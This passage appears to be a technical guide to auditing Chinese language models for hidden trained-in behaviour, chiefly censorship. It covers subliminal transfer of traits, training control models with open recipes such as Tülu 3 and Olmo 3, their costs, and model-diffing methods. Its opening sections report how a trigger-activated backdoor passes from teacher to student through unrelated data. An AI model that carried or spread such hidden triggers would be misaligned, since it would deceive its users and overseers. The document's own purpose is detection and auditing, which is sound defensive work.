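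Behaviour that depends on a trigger can pass from teacher to student in this way. In *Beyond Owls*, Dubiński, Sztyber-Betley and colleagues (2026) trained a teacher to answer in French whenever the prompt contained a female name. Three students from the same Qwen model then learned from about 90,000 of the teacher's number sequences, which contained neither names nor French. The students answered in French on 23.5 per cent of prompts with female names (from 15.0 to 38.8 per cent, depending on the student), and never when the name was male or absent.

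These students were trained on the teacher's probabilities for each possible next token, whereas most open datasets contain only finished text. A student trained only on the written numbers needed 4.5 million sequences and ended at 8.5 per cent. In a separate experiment, Dubiński and colleagues found that a Qwen teacher's skill at counting letters did not transfer to Nvidia's Nemotron, which scored 9.5 per cent against 9.3 per cent for its control. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) also reports no transfer of animal preferences between Olmo and Qwen in either direction.

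Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) found that it disappeared when they trained all of a model's weights instead of using LoRA, which trains only a small addition to them. The effect also depended on the system prompt, the standing instruction at the start of a conversation. In one test, a preference for wolves appeared in 50.4 per cent of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 12.9 per cent when it was empty.

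In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) did get transfer while training all the weights, though in a model with only 160 million parameters. They also found weak transfer between different models. When teacher and student were the same Pythia model, 97 per cent of students ended up with a stronger preference than any control student, and the median gain among those students was 35.3 percentage points. Between the Pythia and Olmo families, this happened in 14 per cent of cases, with a median gain of 2.5 points.

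A typical open recipe trains all the weights on finished text from many teachers. On this evidence, subliminal transfer would probably be weak under such a recipe, but none of these experiments measured it in such a mixture. Dubiński and colleagues point out that real training sets are larger and more varied than theirs and may overlap in meaning with the trait, which could strengthen the transfer. It is safer to keep the developer's outputs out of the control's data, even when they look harmless.

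### Filtering the data

*On Mitigation of Subliminal Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) warns that filtering text by its meaning may not control which traits a student inherits. An auditor should therefore filter by author first, listing the teachers behind every dataset and removing everything the developer's chat models wrote, including the older and smaller models. Searching the answers for a company's name will not find all of this text, because Lambert and colleagues had already removed supervised answers that mention models or their developers. This stops a control from claiming to be ChatGPT but also removes clues to who wrote the text.

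If nobody recorded the author of the answers, the auditor can keep the prompts and generate new answers with an unrelated teacher model. Blank and colleagues used Qwen3 models to do this for the whole Tülu 3 preference set. An auditor of Qwen would need a different teacher, and should test that teacher for the suspected behaviour before using it.

Filtering by topic comes second. Ten examples were enough to induce censorship in the Taiwan experiment, so it is worth finding and reading every remaining answer on the suspected subject. If a dataset's origin is still unclear, the auditor can train the control with and without it. If including the dataset moves the measurement towards the developer's model, the dataset is a likely source of contamination.

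*Defence against the dark arts of distillation* (2026), one of the early attempts to detect subliminal transfer directly, presents a method that identifies and blocks a transferred trait without knowing in advance what it is. Its experiments used a single Qwen chat model with 7 billion parameters, and it leaves to future work the case that matters most here, behaviour activated by a trigger.

A control can also be trained without an outside teacher. In INFUSER, one copy of the base model writes questions and answers from textbook passages, and a second copy learns to solve them. Chen and colleagues showed that this works for reasoning, but nobody appears to have built a general chat control this way. Human-written answers also remove the need for an outside teacher, but they are scarce. No Robots, a set written by expert annotators, supplied 9,500 of the roughly 939,000 prompts in Tülu 3's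 supervised data.

### Different recipes and different seeds

An auditor who can train more than one control could repeat a single recipe with different random seeds or use different recipes. Changing the seed alters chance details such as the order of the training examples, so the auditor can measure training noise. Using different recipes lets the auditor measure the effect of design choices, such as which teacher model generated the answers or how much safety data to include. The developer made such choices too, so using different recipes is a more direct way to test whether its model is unusual.

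Changing the random seed used in fine-tuning often has little effect on a model's average performance. Lambert and colleagues ran the supervised stage of their 8-billion-parameter model with five seeds, and average benchmark scores ranged only from 59.8 to 60.1. With three seeds at 70 billion parameters, they ranged from 70.0 to 72.6. Averages over many benchmarks can hide larger swings in a single behaviour, so the auditor should measure seed noise in the behaviour being audited. Design choices can matter far more than seeds. When Blank and colleagues swapped the preferred and rejected answers, sycophancy fell from 35 to 0.6 per cent.

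A simple model shows why many seeds cannot replace several recipes. Write the measurement for recipe r and seed s as

m(r, s) = μ + a(r) + e(r, s)

where μ is the average over all reasonable recipes, a(r) is the effect of the recipe's design and e(r, s) is training noise. If the design effects have standard deviation σ_a and the noise has standard deviation σ_e, the average over R independently chosen recipes with S seeds each estimates μ with a standard error of

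√(σ_a²/R + σ_e²/(RS))

If σ_a is 10 percentage points and σ_e is 2, ten seeds of one recipe give a standard error of about 10.0 points, hardly better than a single run, because extra seeds shrink only the σ_e term. Five recipes with one seed each give about 4.6 points from half as many runs. A sensible plan is to spend most of the budget on different recipes and repeat one or two of them to estimate the noise.

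The formula assumes that the recipes are independent, and open recipes often are not. Olmo 3 builds partly on Tülu 3's data, and both come from the Allen Institute. Models from five recipes that all use GPT-4o's answers may share its habits, and would then provide less evidence than the formula suggests. The auditor should compare the controls' trainers, datasets and teacher models, and prefer a smaller set with little in common to a larger one built from the same sources.

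## Training a control with an open recipe

Most Chinese bases have no suitable published control, so the auditor has to train one. Tülu 3, which the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) released in November 2024, is a good recipe to start from. Ai2 designed it for another organisation's base, Meta's Llama 3.1, and its *Tulu3 Reproduction* lists the commands for nearly every training run. Newer recipes exist, but for an audit of a Chinese model they have a drawback that Tülu 3 mostly avoids.

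### Supervised fine-tuning

The first stage trains the base on 939,344 prompts with answers. Lambert and colleagues chose them to cover particular skills:

| Category | Prompts | Main content |
|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 334,252 | Mostly synthetic problems with worked solutions |
| Coding | 142,275 | Synthetic programming tasks |
| General conversation | 116,872 | Mostly real users' chats from the WildChat collection |
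| Safety and non-compliance | 110,983 | Harmful requests, jailbreak attempts and harmless lookalikes |
| Knowledge recall | 104,982 | Older language-task collections, scientific papers, tables |
| Multilingual | 100,000 | The Aya collection |
| Precise instruction following | 29,980 | Requests with checkable constraints, such as a word limit |

The safety category matters most for an audit of refusals. About 11,000 of its prompts come from CoCoNot, a collection of requests that a model should decline or correct, sometimes for reasons other than harm, such as a false premise. WildJailbreak and WildGuardMix supply 50,000 prompts each. They include harmless requests that sound dangerous, which teach the model not to refuse too much. A control learns many of its refusals from this data, so the auditor should read it before deciding which refusals to measure.

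Two sets of prompts in the mix affect how a control describes itself. The conversation category contains 240 prompts that teach the model that it is Tülu and that Ai2 made it. An auditor who keeps them can expect the control to answer questions about its identity differently from the developer's model. *OLMo-Detect* (2026) describes a revised mix of 866,138 prompts that Ai2 used for some of its own models. The revised mix drops prompts that mention a date cutoff, because Ai2 found that they made models invent cutoffs of their own and begin answers with "As an AI language model". It also drops synthetic maths prompts on which five sampled solutions produced no majority answer.

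The main settings for all three stages, as Ai2 gives them, are:

| Setting | Supervised | Preference tuning | Reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Base | Supervised checkpoint | Preference-tuned checkpoint |
| Learning rate, 8B | 5 × 10⁻⁶ | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 3 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Learning rate, 70B | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 2 × 10⁻⁷ | 1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Passes over the data | 2 | 1 | Many |
| Batch size | 128 | 128 | 224 (8B), 640 (70B) |
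| Maximum length in tokens | 4,096 | 2,048 | 2,048 for the prompt, 2,048 for the answer |

An auditor with fewer GPUs can keep the batch size at 128 by accumulating gradients over more steps. The supervised stage ran on 64 GPUs with two accumulation steps, and eight GPUs with 16 steps give the same batch size. Ai2 describes most of the commands as "almost" exact, so a rerun should produce a similar but not identical model.

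### Length-normalised preference tuning

The second stage uses a variant of DPO. For each prompt x, the data contain a chosen answer y_c and a rejected answer y_r. Training minimises the average over all pairs of

L = −log σ( (β/|y_c|) · log[π_θ(y_c|x) / π_ref(y_c|x)] − (β/|y_r|) · log[π_θ(y_r|x) / π_ref(y_r|x)] )

Here π_θ(y|x) is the probability that the model being trained gives to answer y, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability under a frozen copy of the supervised checkpoint. |y| is the number of tokens in the answer. σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. The constant β sets how strongly the loss responds to a change in probability, and Ai2 uses β = 5.

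Suppose training has raised the log-probability of a 200-token chosen answer by 4 and lowered that of a 100-token rejected answer by 1. The changes per token are 0.02 and −0.01, so the expression inside σ is 5 × 0.02 + 5 × 0.01 = 0.15. The loss has fallen to about 0.62 from log 2 ≈ 0.69 at the start, when both ratios were 1.

Standard DPO omits the division by |y|. The log-probability of an answer is a sum over its tokens, so a long answer can change the loss more than a short one. Since judges tend to prefer longer answers, the model may learn to write longer answers as well as better ones. Dividing by |y| reduces this effect and also explains the large β, because changes per token are much smaller than changes per answer.

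### Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards

In the last stage the model answers about 30,000 prompts whose answers a program can check. Half are school and competition maths problems with known results, and the others are instructions with testable constraints. Training maximises

E[v(x, y)] − β · KL(π_θ(·|x) ‖ π_ref(·|x))

where y is an answer that the model samples for prompt x, and v(x, y) is 10 if the answer passes the check and 0 if it fails. The KL divergence measures how far the model's distribution of answers has moved from that of π_ref, which is now the preference-tuned checkpoint. Here β is the price of moving away, and it has a different value from the β in DPO: 0.05 for the 8B model and 0.07 for the 70B.

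The algorithm is proximal policy optimisation (PPO). A second network, the value model, predicts the reward, and training makes an answer more likely if it earns more reward than predicted. Ai2 starts the value model from a reward model trained on the preference pairs, but gives the reward model's scores a weight of zero. v does not reward a polite tone, a refusal or a political opinion, so if the control has unusual habits in these areas, the auditor should look first at the data from the two earlier stages.

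Ai2 changed this stage for its largest model, which has 405 billion parameters. *Scaling the Tülu 3 post-training recipes* (2025) reports that competition maths alone worked better for this model than the broader set of prompts. The team used an 8B value model to save computation, and stopped training earlier than planned because it ran out of compute.

### What has replaced Tülu 3

Ai2 first applied the recipe to its own OLMo 2 models. According to *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), it changed the recipe by focusing on permissively licensed data and extending the final stage of reinforcement learning. For a revised 8B model, Tülu 3.1, Ai2 replaced PPO with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). GRPO samples several answers to each prompt (16 here) and compares each answer's reward with those of the others in its group, so it needs no value model.

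Olmo 3, released in November 2025, is the fuller successor. Its chat version trains on 2,152,112 supervised prompts, 259,922 preference pairs and 171,950 reinforcement learning prompts. *Olmo 3* describes a form of GRPO in which the advantage of answer i, the number that decides how strongly training promotes or suppresses it, is

A_i = r_i − (r_1 + … + r_G)/G

for G answers with rewards r_1 to r_G. The KL penalty is gone, so nothing in the objective explicitly holds the model near its starting point. Rewards now also come from running code against tests and, for open-ended chat, from a judge model.

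The chat version's supervised stage starts from a model that Ai2 had already trained on long written-out reasoning, rather than from the base, which raised the average score on a set of benchmarks from 44.5 to 47.8. Alibaba's QwQ-32B generated the reasoning for many of the maths, code and instruction-following prompts, and DeepSeek R1 generated it for the chat and safety prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3-32B is the usual judge in reinforcement learning. Ai2 filtered out reasoning that contained "Chinese political values", among other things, but such a filter can miss subtler habits.

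Tülu 3 is therefore a better choice for auditing a Qwen or DeepSeek model, once the auditor has replaced the answers that the developer's models contributed to its preference pairs. Because Tülu 3 is older, it contains little of the long reasoning or tool use that developers now train into their models, so a control will differ from a recent model in both. Auditors can limit this problem by switching the developer's model to its non-reasoning mode, if it has one, and by leaving tool use out of the comparison.

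Newer open model families offer other recipes. *Represented but misread* (2026) studies Apertus 1.5 8B alongside OLMo 2 and Olmo 3 because the developers of all three released a checkpoint after each post-training stage. Apertus uses the stages in a different order: supervised fine-tuning, reinforcement learning, DPO and then a final alignment stage. A control trained in that order would help show whether a result depends on the order used in Tülu 3.

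Rerunning single stages of these recipes is practical. For a study of how to detect training data, *WildTrace* (2026) trained the Olmo 3 7B base on the published supervised set for two epochs, then ran preference tuning and reinforcement learning from the corresponding Olmo 3 checkpoints. The preference stage took eight GPUs. However, the supervised run started from the base model, whereas Ai2 had started from a reasoning model. A control trained directly from the base would avoid the long reasoning by QwQ and R1, but not all of QwQ's text. According to *Olmo 3*, the chat data include about 99,000 science prompts from a collection that QwQ had answered, and Ai2 removed only the reasoning from those answers. An auditor of a Qwen model would have to replace or drop these examples.

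### Adapting the recipe to another base

According to the documentation for Ai2's training code, *open instruct*, most language models in the standard Hugging Face format should work, perhaps with adjustments for the tokenizer. But a run that finishes without errors may still produce a poor control, so several parts of the recipe need attention.

**Chat template.** Tülu 3 marks conversation turns with its own template. An auditor should replace it with the developer's template where possible, so that both chat models can receive exactly the same tokens. If each model needs its own format, the format may cause differences in their answers. It affects comparisons of activations more, because the markers just before an answer are a natural place to measure whether a model is about to refuse, and different templates put different tokens there.

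The developer's template may also bring out behavior that the base model already learned. For example, if the developer mixed conversations in this format into pretraining and some contained evasive answers, the chat model would have learned from them even without the suspicious part of its post-training. A control that uses the same template is more likely to show the same effect.

Mistakes are still possible when both models use the same template. Qwen2.5's template inserts a default system prompt naming Qwen and Alibaba Cloud if the user supplies none, so the auditor should explicitly set the same system prompt for both models. Some templates have a section for reasoning that the Tülu 3 data can't fill. The simplest solution is to train and test in the format the template uses when reasoning is off. If a ready-made control such as Tülu 3 70B uses a different template from the developer's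 model, the auditor can test each model in several formats or retrain the control.

The control has to keep the base's tokenizer, because the base's weights only work with that vocabulary. The auditor needs to check which token ends a turn and confirm that training includes it. Tülu 3's reinforcement learning gives a reward of −10 to any answer that doesn't stop properly, so if the code looks for the wrong token, it will penalize good answers. The auditor also needs to check length limits, because the same text can take more tokens in one vocabulary than in another, and a limit of 4,096 tokens will then cut off more of it.

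**Learning rate.** Published values differ widely, even for models of similar size. For supervised fine-tuning at 7 or 8 billion parameters, Ai2 used 5 × 10⁻⁶ for Tülu 3, while *WildTrace* used 8 × 10⁻⁵ for Olmo 3, 16 times as much. Those runs also differed in sequence length and other settings, so neither value will necessarily suit another run. The Olmo 3 team tried four learning rates for the supervised stage of its 32B model and chose among the resulting models using benchmarks and then informal conversations, which it calls "vibe tests".

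An auditor should select the control's checkpoint by a rule that is fixed in advance and based on general competence. Choosing the checkpoint that refuses least on the suspicious topic would inflate m(D) − m(C).

Some of the answers in Tülu 3's preference data came from the model's own supervised checkpoint, so DPO could correct mistakes that the model makes. With a Qwen base, the published pairs would instead correct the mistakes of a Llama-based model. Ai2 used separate preference sets for the 8B, 70B and 405B models, although all three had Llama bases and nearly the same recipe.

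To build new pairs, the auditor samples answers from the new supervised checkpoint, adds answers from models unconnected with the developer, and has an unconnected judge score them. The best answer becomes y_c and a worse one y_r. The results in *Olmo 3* suggest that the answering models should include weak ones. When Ai2 updated its judge and replaced the answering models with stronger ones, the average benchmark score was 55.4, compared with 55.5 on the old data. The team suspected that the answers were all too good to provide a contrast. Adding weak models raised the score to 56.3, and always rejecting the worst answer raised it to 57.4.

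**Reinforcement learning.** The model writes its own answers at this stage, so the prompts can stay the same. PPO needs a new reward model with the new tokenizer, but GRPO doesn't. Ai2 has since changed the program that checks instruction following, and anyone reproducing Tülu 3 has to select the old version because the new one can't read the old data.

### Teleut 7B, a partial replication on Qwen

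Allura-org, a group outside Ai2, has already tried the first stage on a Qwen base. The model card *Teleut 7b* calls the result "a replication attempt of Tulu 3 on the Qwen 2.5 base models". The group published the model and its complete training configuration on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models.

The trainer fine-tuned the base model Qwen2.5-7B for one epoch on Tülu 3's supervised data. The run used eight H100 GPUs, each processing eight examples at a time and accumulating gradients over two steps, for a batch size of 8 × 8 × 2 = 128. The learning rate rose to 3.5 × 10⁻⁶ over the first 370 steps and then fell along a cosine curve. The configuration contains no LoRA settings, so the run trained all the weights. It computed the loss only on the answers. Conversations used ChatML, the format Qwen's own chat template is based on.

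Teleut trained for one epoch on 939,344 examples with a batch size of 128, which is about 7,340 updates. Tülu 3's 8B model trained for two epochs, or about 14,680 updates, at a higher peak learning rate. Teleut also had no preference tuning or reinforcement learning. Its benchmark scores show a usable chat model, but they are the scores of a more lightly trained version of Tülu 3's supervised checkpoint.

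How much the missing stages matter depends on what the auditor measures. *Olmo 3* reports scores for its 7B chat model after each stage. On AlpacaEval, in which a judge model compares answers to everyday requests, the score was 21.8 after supervised fine-tuning, 43.3 after DPO and 40.9 after reinforcement learning. On a maths benchmark it rose from 65.1 to 79.6 and then 87.3. The average safety score changed little, from 89.5 to 89.9 and then 87.6. If Qwen's training has similar effects, a control like Teleut would be a poor guide to style or reasoning but a fair one to general safety behaviour. But an average can hide changes in particular habits. In experiments by Blank and colleagues, preference data alone nearly tripled sycophancy.

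Teleut's configuration file may be its most useful part for an auditor. Auditors can use it to train their own copy if they doubt the uploaded weights, and can add the missing training stages to that copy if they want a fuller control.

### Full fine-tuning or LoRA

LoRA freezes the base's weights and trains a small addition to some of them. For a weight matrix W with d rows and k columns, the new matrix is

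W′ = W + (α/r) · B · A

where B has d rows and r columns, A has r rows and k columns, and α is a fixed scaling constant. The rank r is usually small. With d = k = 4,096 and r = 16, LoRA trains 2 × 4,096 × 16 = 131,072 numbers in place of 16.8 million, or 0.8 per cent as many.

LoRA mainly saves memory. Full fine-tuning with the common Adam optimiser takes about 16 bytes per parameter: 2 for the weight, 2 for its gradient, 4 for a high-precision copy and 8 for running averages. An 8B model therefore needs about 128 gigabytes before counting activations, compared with roughly 16 gigabytes for a frozen copy plus a small LoRA addition. LoRA reduces computation much less. A training step spends about a third of its arithmetic on the forward pass, a third on passing gradients back through the layers and a third on gradients for the weights, and LoRA removes most of the last third but not the first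 two.

A control should differ from the developer's model in as few irrelevant ways as possible. The developer probably trained all the weights, so training the control with LoRA would add a difference in method. LoRA may also change which habits the control picks up from its data, as it did in the subliminal learning experiments by Nief and colleagues. Chat templates can also cause problems. If the base model never saw the template's turn markers in pretraining, the control has to learn them during fine-tuning, and a LoRA run that freezes the token embeddings can't adjust the markers' embeddings directly.

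For comparisons of weights, the problem is mathematical. Let Δ_D be the change that the developer's post-training made to one matrix, and let s₁ ≥ s₂ ≥ … be its singular values, which give the size of the change along each of its independent directions. A LoRA control's change to that matrix has rank at most r. The cosine similarity between the two changes can therefore never exceed

√(s₁² + … + s_r²) / √(s₁² + s₂² + …)

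If the developer's change were spread evenly over 4,096 directions, a rank-16 control could reach a similarity to it of at most √(16/4,096) ≈ 0.06. Real changes are more concentrated, so the limit is usually higher, and the auditor can calculate it from the developer's weights. LoRA also leaves some matrices untouched, and in those only the developer's model will appear to have changed, whatever the training data contained.

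LoRA is still useful for preliminary work, such as finding errors in the template, comparing teacher models or checking whether one dataset changes the result. The auditor can measure outputs and activations as usual, because LoRA's addition can be merged into W. Full fine-tuning, which Ai2 used for the Tülu 3 models, is safer for the controls that will support a conclusion.

### What a control costs

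The next table combines the GPU counts and running times that Lambert and colleagues report for Tülu 3. The figures marked "est." are the 70B figures multiplied by 405/70. The totals leave out the reward model, failed runs, data generation and evaluation.

| H100 GPU-hours | 8B | 70B | 405B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised | 32 × 6 = 192 | 64 × 50 = 3,200 | 18,500 (est.) |
| Preference tuning | 8 × 10 = 80 | 64 × 19 = 1,216 | 7,000 (est.) |
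| Reinforcement learning | 8 × 65 = 520 | 48 × 60 = 2,880 | 256 × 46 = 11,776 |
| Total | 792 | 7,296 | about 37,300 |
| Cost at $2 per GPU-hour | $1,600 | $14,600 | $75,000 |

The price of $2 per GPU-hour comes from *Olmo 3*. Reproducing Teleut would cost even less than the 8B model. Its single epoch is half of Tülu 3's supervised stage and would take about 96 GPU-hours, or 12 hours on eight GPUs, for roughly $200. At that price an auditor can afford to train controls with several different recipes, which a good estimate of ordinary variation requires.

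Searching for good settings can cost more than the final run, especially with long reasoning data. For the supervised stage of its 32B reasoning model, the Olmo 3 team tested four learning rates, each on 256 GPUs for 36 hours, which took 36,864 GPU-hours in total, or about $74,000. Extending the reinforcement learning by 21 days on 224 GPUs took another 113,000 GPU-hours, or about $226,000. Few auditors could spend that much on one control, and an auditor studying only refusals or political answers doesn't need to.

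The largest Chinese models are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many sub-networks, called experts, and sends each token to only a few of them. DeepSeek-V3 uses only about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token. The computation depends mainly on the 37 billion, and the memory mainly on the full 671 billion.

At 16 bytes per parameter, full fine-tuning of such a base needs 671 billion × 16 bytes ≈ 10.7 terabytes. That fills 134 GPUs with 80 gigabytes each before any activations, so 256 GPUs is a realistic minimum. For the computation, one can start from the 70B total:

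7,296 × 37/70 ≈ 3,860 GPU-hours

This estimate assumes that the GPUs would work as efficiently as they did on the 70B model. They almost certainly wouldn't, because they would have to exchange far more data, and some experts would sit idle while others were busy. If efficiency is three to six times worse (a guess), the run would take about 11,600 to 23,100 GPU-hours, or two to four days on 256 GPUs, and cost $23,000 to $46,000. A run on the dense 405B model would cost about $75,000, which serves as a rough upper bound because that model does far more computation per token.

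Trying four learning rates in the supervised stage would add three supervised runs. Each takes 3,200 × 37/70 ≈ 1,690 GPU-hours at the 70B model's efficiency, or 5,100 to 10,100 after the same correction. This raises the total to between $54,000 and $107,000, not counting the engineers' time. Getting a model of this size to train stably may take weeks of skilled work, and Ai2 had to limit its search for good settings even at 405B because of the expense.

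The auditor can adapt these estimates to another base by substituting that model's total and active parameter counts. Moonshot's Kimi K2, with about 1 trillion parameters and 32 billion active, would need slightly less computation than DeepSeek-V3 but more memory, about 16 terabytes. LoRA requires much less hardware. DeepSeek-V3's frozen weights take 1.3 terabytes at 2 bytes each, so three eight-GPU machines could hold them with some room for training.

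All of this requires a published base model, which developers don't always provide. *Olmo 3* notes that Alibaba released no base for Qwen3-32B, so nobody outside the company can train a control for that model. An auditor could study a smaller Qwen3 model whose base is public, such as Qwen3-8B, but the result would apply only to the smaller model, because Alibaba may have post-trained the two differently.

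## Comparing outputs, activations and weights across the three models

An auditor who suspects censorship can count refusals in the developer's model, the control and the base, but an auditor with no particular suspicion needs a method that searches for differences. Published model diffing methods search outputs, activations or weights, but nearly all of them compare a fine-tuned model only with its base. Petrowitsch and colleagues knew of no earlier test of these methods against matched controls, and no published study appears to have used an independent fine-tune as a control with any of them. The three-model versions below are therefore untested, though their arithmetic is simple.

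### Sampled answers

The most direct approach is to give the models the same prompts and compare what they write. Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, automate this without any access to the models' internals. They gave two models 1,000 prompts from the WildChat collection of real conversations. Another language model listed the differences between each pair of answers, and software grouped similar differences into clusters. A language model then summarised each cluster as a hypothesis, such as "model A uses more tables". Finally, a judge model tested the hypotheses on 500 new prompts, using two scores:

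frequency = pairs of answers in which the behaviour appears / all pairs

accuracy = pairs in which the hypothesis picks the right model / pairs in which the behaviour appears

The procedure revealed undocumented changes in style between two versions of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite. For example, the newer version used tables in 13.9 per cent of its answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for the older one. Comparing answers can detect only differences that appear in them. Kempf and colleagues also tested a model trained to assume that its user was a woman, and it never stated this assumption in its answers to these prompts.

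This procedure doesn't require one model to descend from the other, so an auditor can run it unchanged on the developer's model and each control, but the results are interpreted differently. If a hypothesis separates the developer's model from only one control, it probably describes that control. If it separates the developer's model from all of them, the auditor can test it on the base model in several formats, as with refusal rates, to see whose training caused the difference.

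Both chat models should use the same template, system prompt, sampling temperature and length limit. The auditor should sample several answers to each prompt. If the developer's model starts a refusal with probability 0.51 and the control with probability 0.49, always taking the most likely token can make the developer's model always refuse and the control never refuse, even though the two probabilities are almost equal.

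### Next-token probabilities

Sampled answers discard most of what a model computes. An auditor with the weights can instead compare the probabilities that two models give to every possible next token. The usual measure is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which for a text x is

KL(D‖B) = Σ_v p_D(v|x) · log[p_D(v|x) / p_B(v|x)]

where v runs over the vocabulary. It is zero when the two models give identical probabilities. The models have to read the same text, because once their own answers part ways, they are predicting continuations of different sentences. The text shouldn't come only from the developer's model either, since that model will naturally find its own answers likelier than the control does.

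An auditor should calculate the divergence between the developer's model and the control directly, as KL(D‖C), and then consult the base to see which model moved. Refusal rates can be compared by subtraction, but subtracting the two models' divergences from the base can hide a large difference between them. Suppose the base gives each of three tokens a probability of 1/3, the developer's model gives them 0.8, 0.1 and 0.1, and the control gives them 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. Each chat model diverges from the base by 0.46, so subtracting gives zero, even though the two models differ strongly, with KL(D‖C) = 1.46.

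Kempf and colleagues used the divergence to find the tokens on which two models disagreed most, but the differences were mostly in formatting. Models trained with independent recipes will also format answers differently, so the largest values of KL(D‖C) may be equally uninformative. Comparing the average divergence on a suspected topic with the average on neutral topics would remove some of the effect of formatting, as long as the formatting differences are similar on both.

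### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, look for words that fine-tuning has made slightly more likely everywhere. A model fine-tuned on baking may raise the score of "cake" even in a news article, though not by enough to write it. The method uses logits, the scores that a model gives to all tokens before converting them into probabilities. For each token v after a text x, it computes

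Δ(v, x) = ℓ_FT(v, x) − ℓ_B(v, x)

where ℓ_FT and ℓ_B are the logits of the fine-tuned model and the base. Kocher and colleagues recommend doing this at the first 30 positions of 1,000 web texts, which gives 30,000 contexts. In each context they note the 100 tokens with the largest Δ, then rank the whole vocabulary by how often each token made the list.

Ordinary changes can easily fill such a ranking. For a Llama model trained on the reasoning of DeepSeek's R1, the top tokens included "Hmm", "Maybe", "Perhaps" and "Okay", as one would expect from a model trained to write out its reasoning. Other rankings might alarm an auditor needlessly. When Kocher and colleagues mixed ordinary web text into the fine-tuning data, pornographic words often rose. They suggest that the web text contained such language, or that the extra training brought back words that earlier instruction training had suppressed.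 A control trained on similar data could show that such a result is harmless.

Diff Mining works better here if the auditor subtracts the control's logits from those of the developer's model before ranking tokens, rather than ranking each chat model against the base and comparing the two lists. Suppose that in some context both kinds of training raise the logit of "Sure" by 6, and the developer's training also raises "sovereignty" by 2. If each list kept only the top token, both would contain "Sure" and the comparison would show no difference. Subtracting first gives ℓ_D − ℓ_C, which is 0 for "Sure" and 2 for "sovereignty". The base cancels, as it did for refusal rates, so this is ordinary Diff Mining with the control in place of the base.

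Tokens that the control's training suppressed will also rank highly. If the control's training lowered a swear word's logit by 3 and the developer's left it unchanged, the word scores 3 and outranks "sovereignty". The auditor should therefore keep only tokens that the developer's model favours over both the control and the base. This check needs log-probabilities, because adding the same constant to all of a model's logits can change the sign of a logit difference without changing the model's probabilities. With several controls, the auditor can score each token by the smallest difference between the developer's model and any control.

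Diff Mining requires models that share a tokenizer, and independent fine-tunes of one base normally do. It runs all three models on plain web text, so there is no need to find a fair chat format for the base. However, a behaviour that appears only in conversation may leave little trace on such text, and Petrowitsch and colleagues showed that the trace can be deliberately removed through training.

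The choice of text affects the ranking. In a model with many planted preferences, multilingual text brought up colour words linked to a preference about answers in Spanish, and maths problems brought up "odds". An auditor interested in Chinese politics should include Chinese and political texts along with general web pages.

Kocher and colleagues also offer a way to split a mixed result into topics. They put the largest positive differences in a matrix M, with one row for each context and one column for each token, and approximate it as the product WH, where W and H contain no negative numbers. Each row of H groups tokens that tend to rise together. For a model trained on false facts about cakes and code comments, one group consisted almost entirely of fragments of all-caps words from the headings of the training documents. An auditor could apply this method to the developer's model and the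 controls together and set aside the groups that appear in both.

### Mean activation differences

The Activation Difference Lens applies a similar idea inside the model. Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, run 10,000 web texts through a fine-tuned model and its original, and record the activations in the middle layer at the first five tokens. At each position j they average the difference over all texts:

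δ_j = average of [h_FT,j(x) − h_B,j(x)]

Here h is the vector of activations, usually a few thousand numbers. They then interpret δ_j with three tools:

- The logit lens applies the model's final output step to δ_j as if it came from the last layer, which gives a ranked list of tokens.
- Patchscope inserts a scaled copy of δ_j into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a word, and records which word the model produces.
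- Steering adds a multiple of δ_j to the activations while the model answers ordinary questions, which exaggerates whatever the fine-tuning taught.

These tools work well on models fine-tuned on narrow data, such as only documents about cakes. The traces of that training remained readable even when the researchers compared the fine-tuned model with the base model, so that the difference also included all of the chat training. Narrow training near the end of a developer's recipe might therefore stand out without a control. But mixing in an equal amount of ordinary text removed most of the trace. A developer's suspicious examples would probably be a small part of a much larger mixture, so a negative result from this method is weak evidence that there are none.

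Chat training alone leaves almost no readable trace. *Narrow Finetuning* compares three base models with their official chat versions, and the tokens were generally no more related to chat than those from a baseline. The exception was Qwen3 1.7B, where one position produced seven Chinese phrases such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". The researchers did not have Alibaba's post-training data, so they could not tell whether these phrases were common in it. If a control trained from the same base on mostly English data produced the same phrases, they would more likely reflect something in the base than Alibaba's choice of data.

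To add a control, the auditor subtracts the control's average activation difference (δ_C) from that of the developer's model (δ_D). The base model's activations cancel again, so δ_D − δ_C is the average activation of the developer's model minus that of the control. The auditor has to subtract before decoding, for the same reason as in Diff Mining. A ranked list shows only the strongest effects, so the effects of ordinary fine-tuning can push the others out.

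Activations from different models are comparable only if the same direction means roughly the same thing in each. Starting from the same base makes this likely, but long training can weaken the match. In Gemma 3 1B, the researchers found that fine-tuning had shifted the activations so much that replacing their component along almost any direction with the base's was disruptive. Two independent fine-tunes may also drift further from each other than either does from the base. An auditor should check that δ_D − δ_C doesn't just reflect this drift, for example by steering both chat models with it and comparing the effects.

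### Crosscoders and the sparsity artefact

An average over thousands of texts can hide a concept that is active in only a few of them. A crosscoder, the tool behind the Gemma 2 comparison described earlier, examines each token separately. It describes the activations of both models with the same dictionary entries, called latents or features:

h_B(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j,B

h_D(x) ≈ Σ_j f_j(x) · d_j,D

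f_j(x) measures how active latent j is, and both models share this value. The decoder vectors d_j,B and d_j,D determine what the latent adds to each model's activations. Constant terms are omitted here. Training makes the two approximations as close as possible to the models' actual activations while allowing only a few latents to be active at once.

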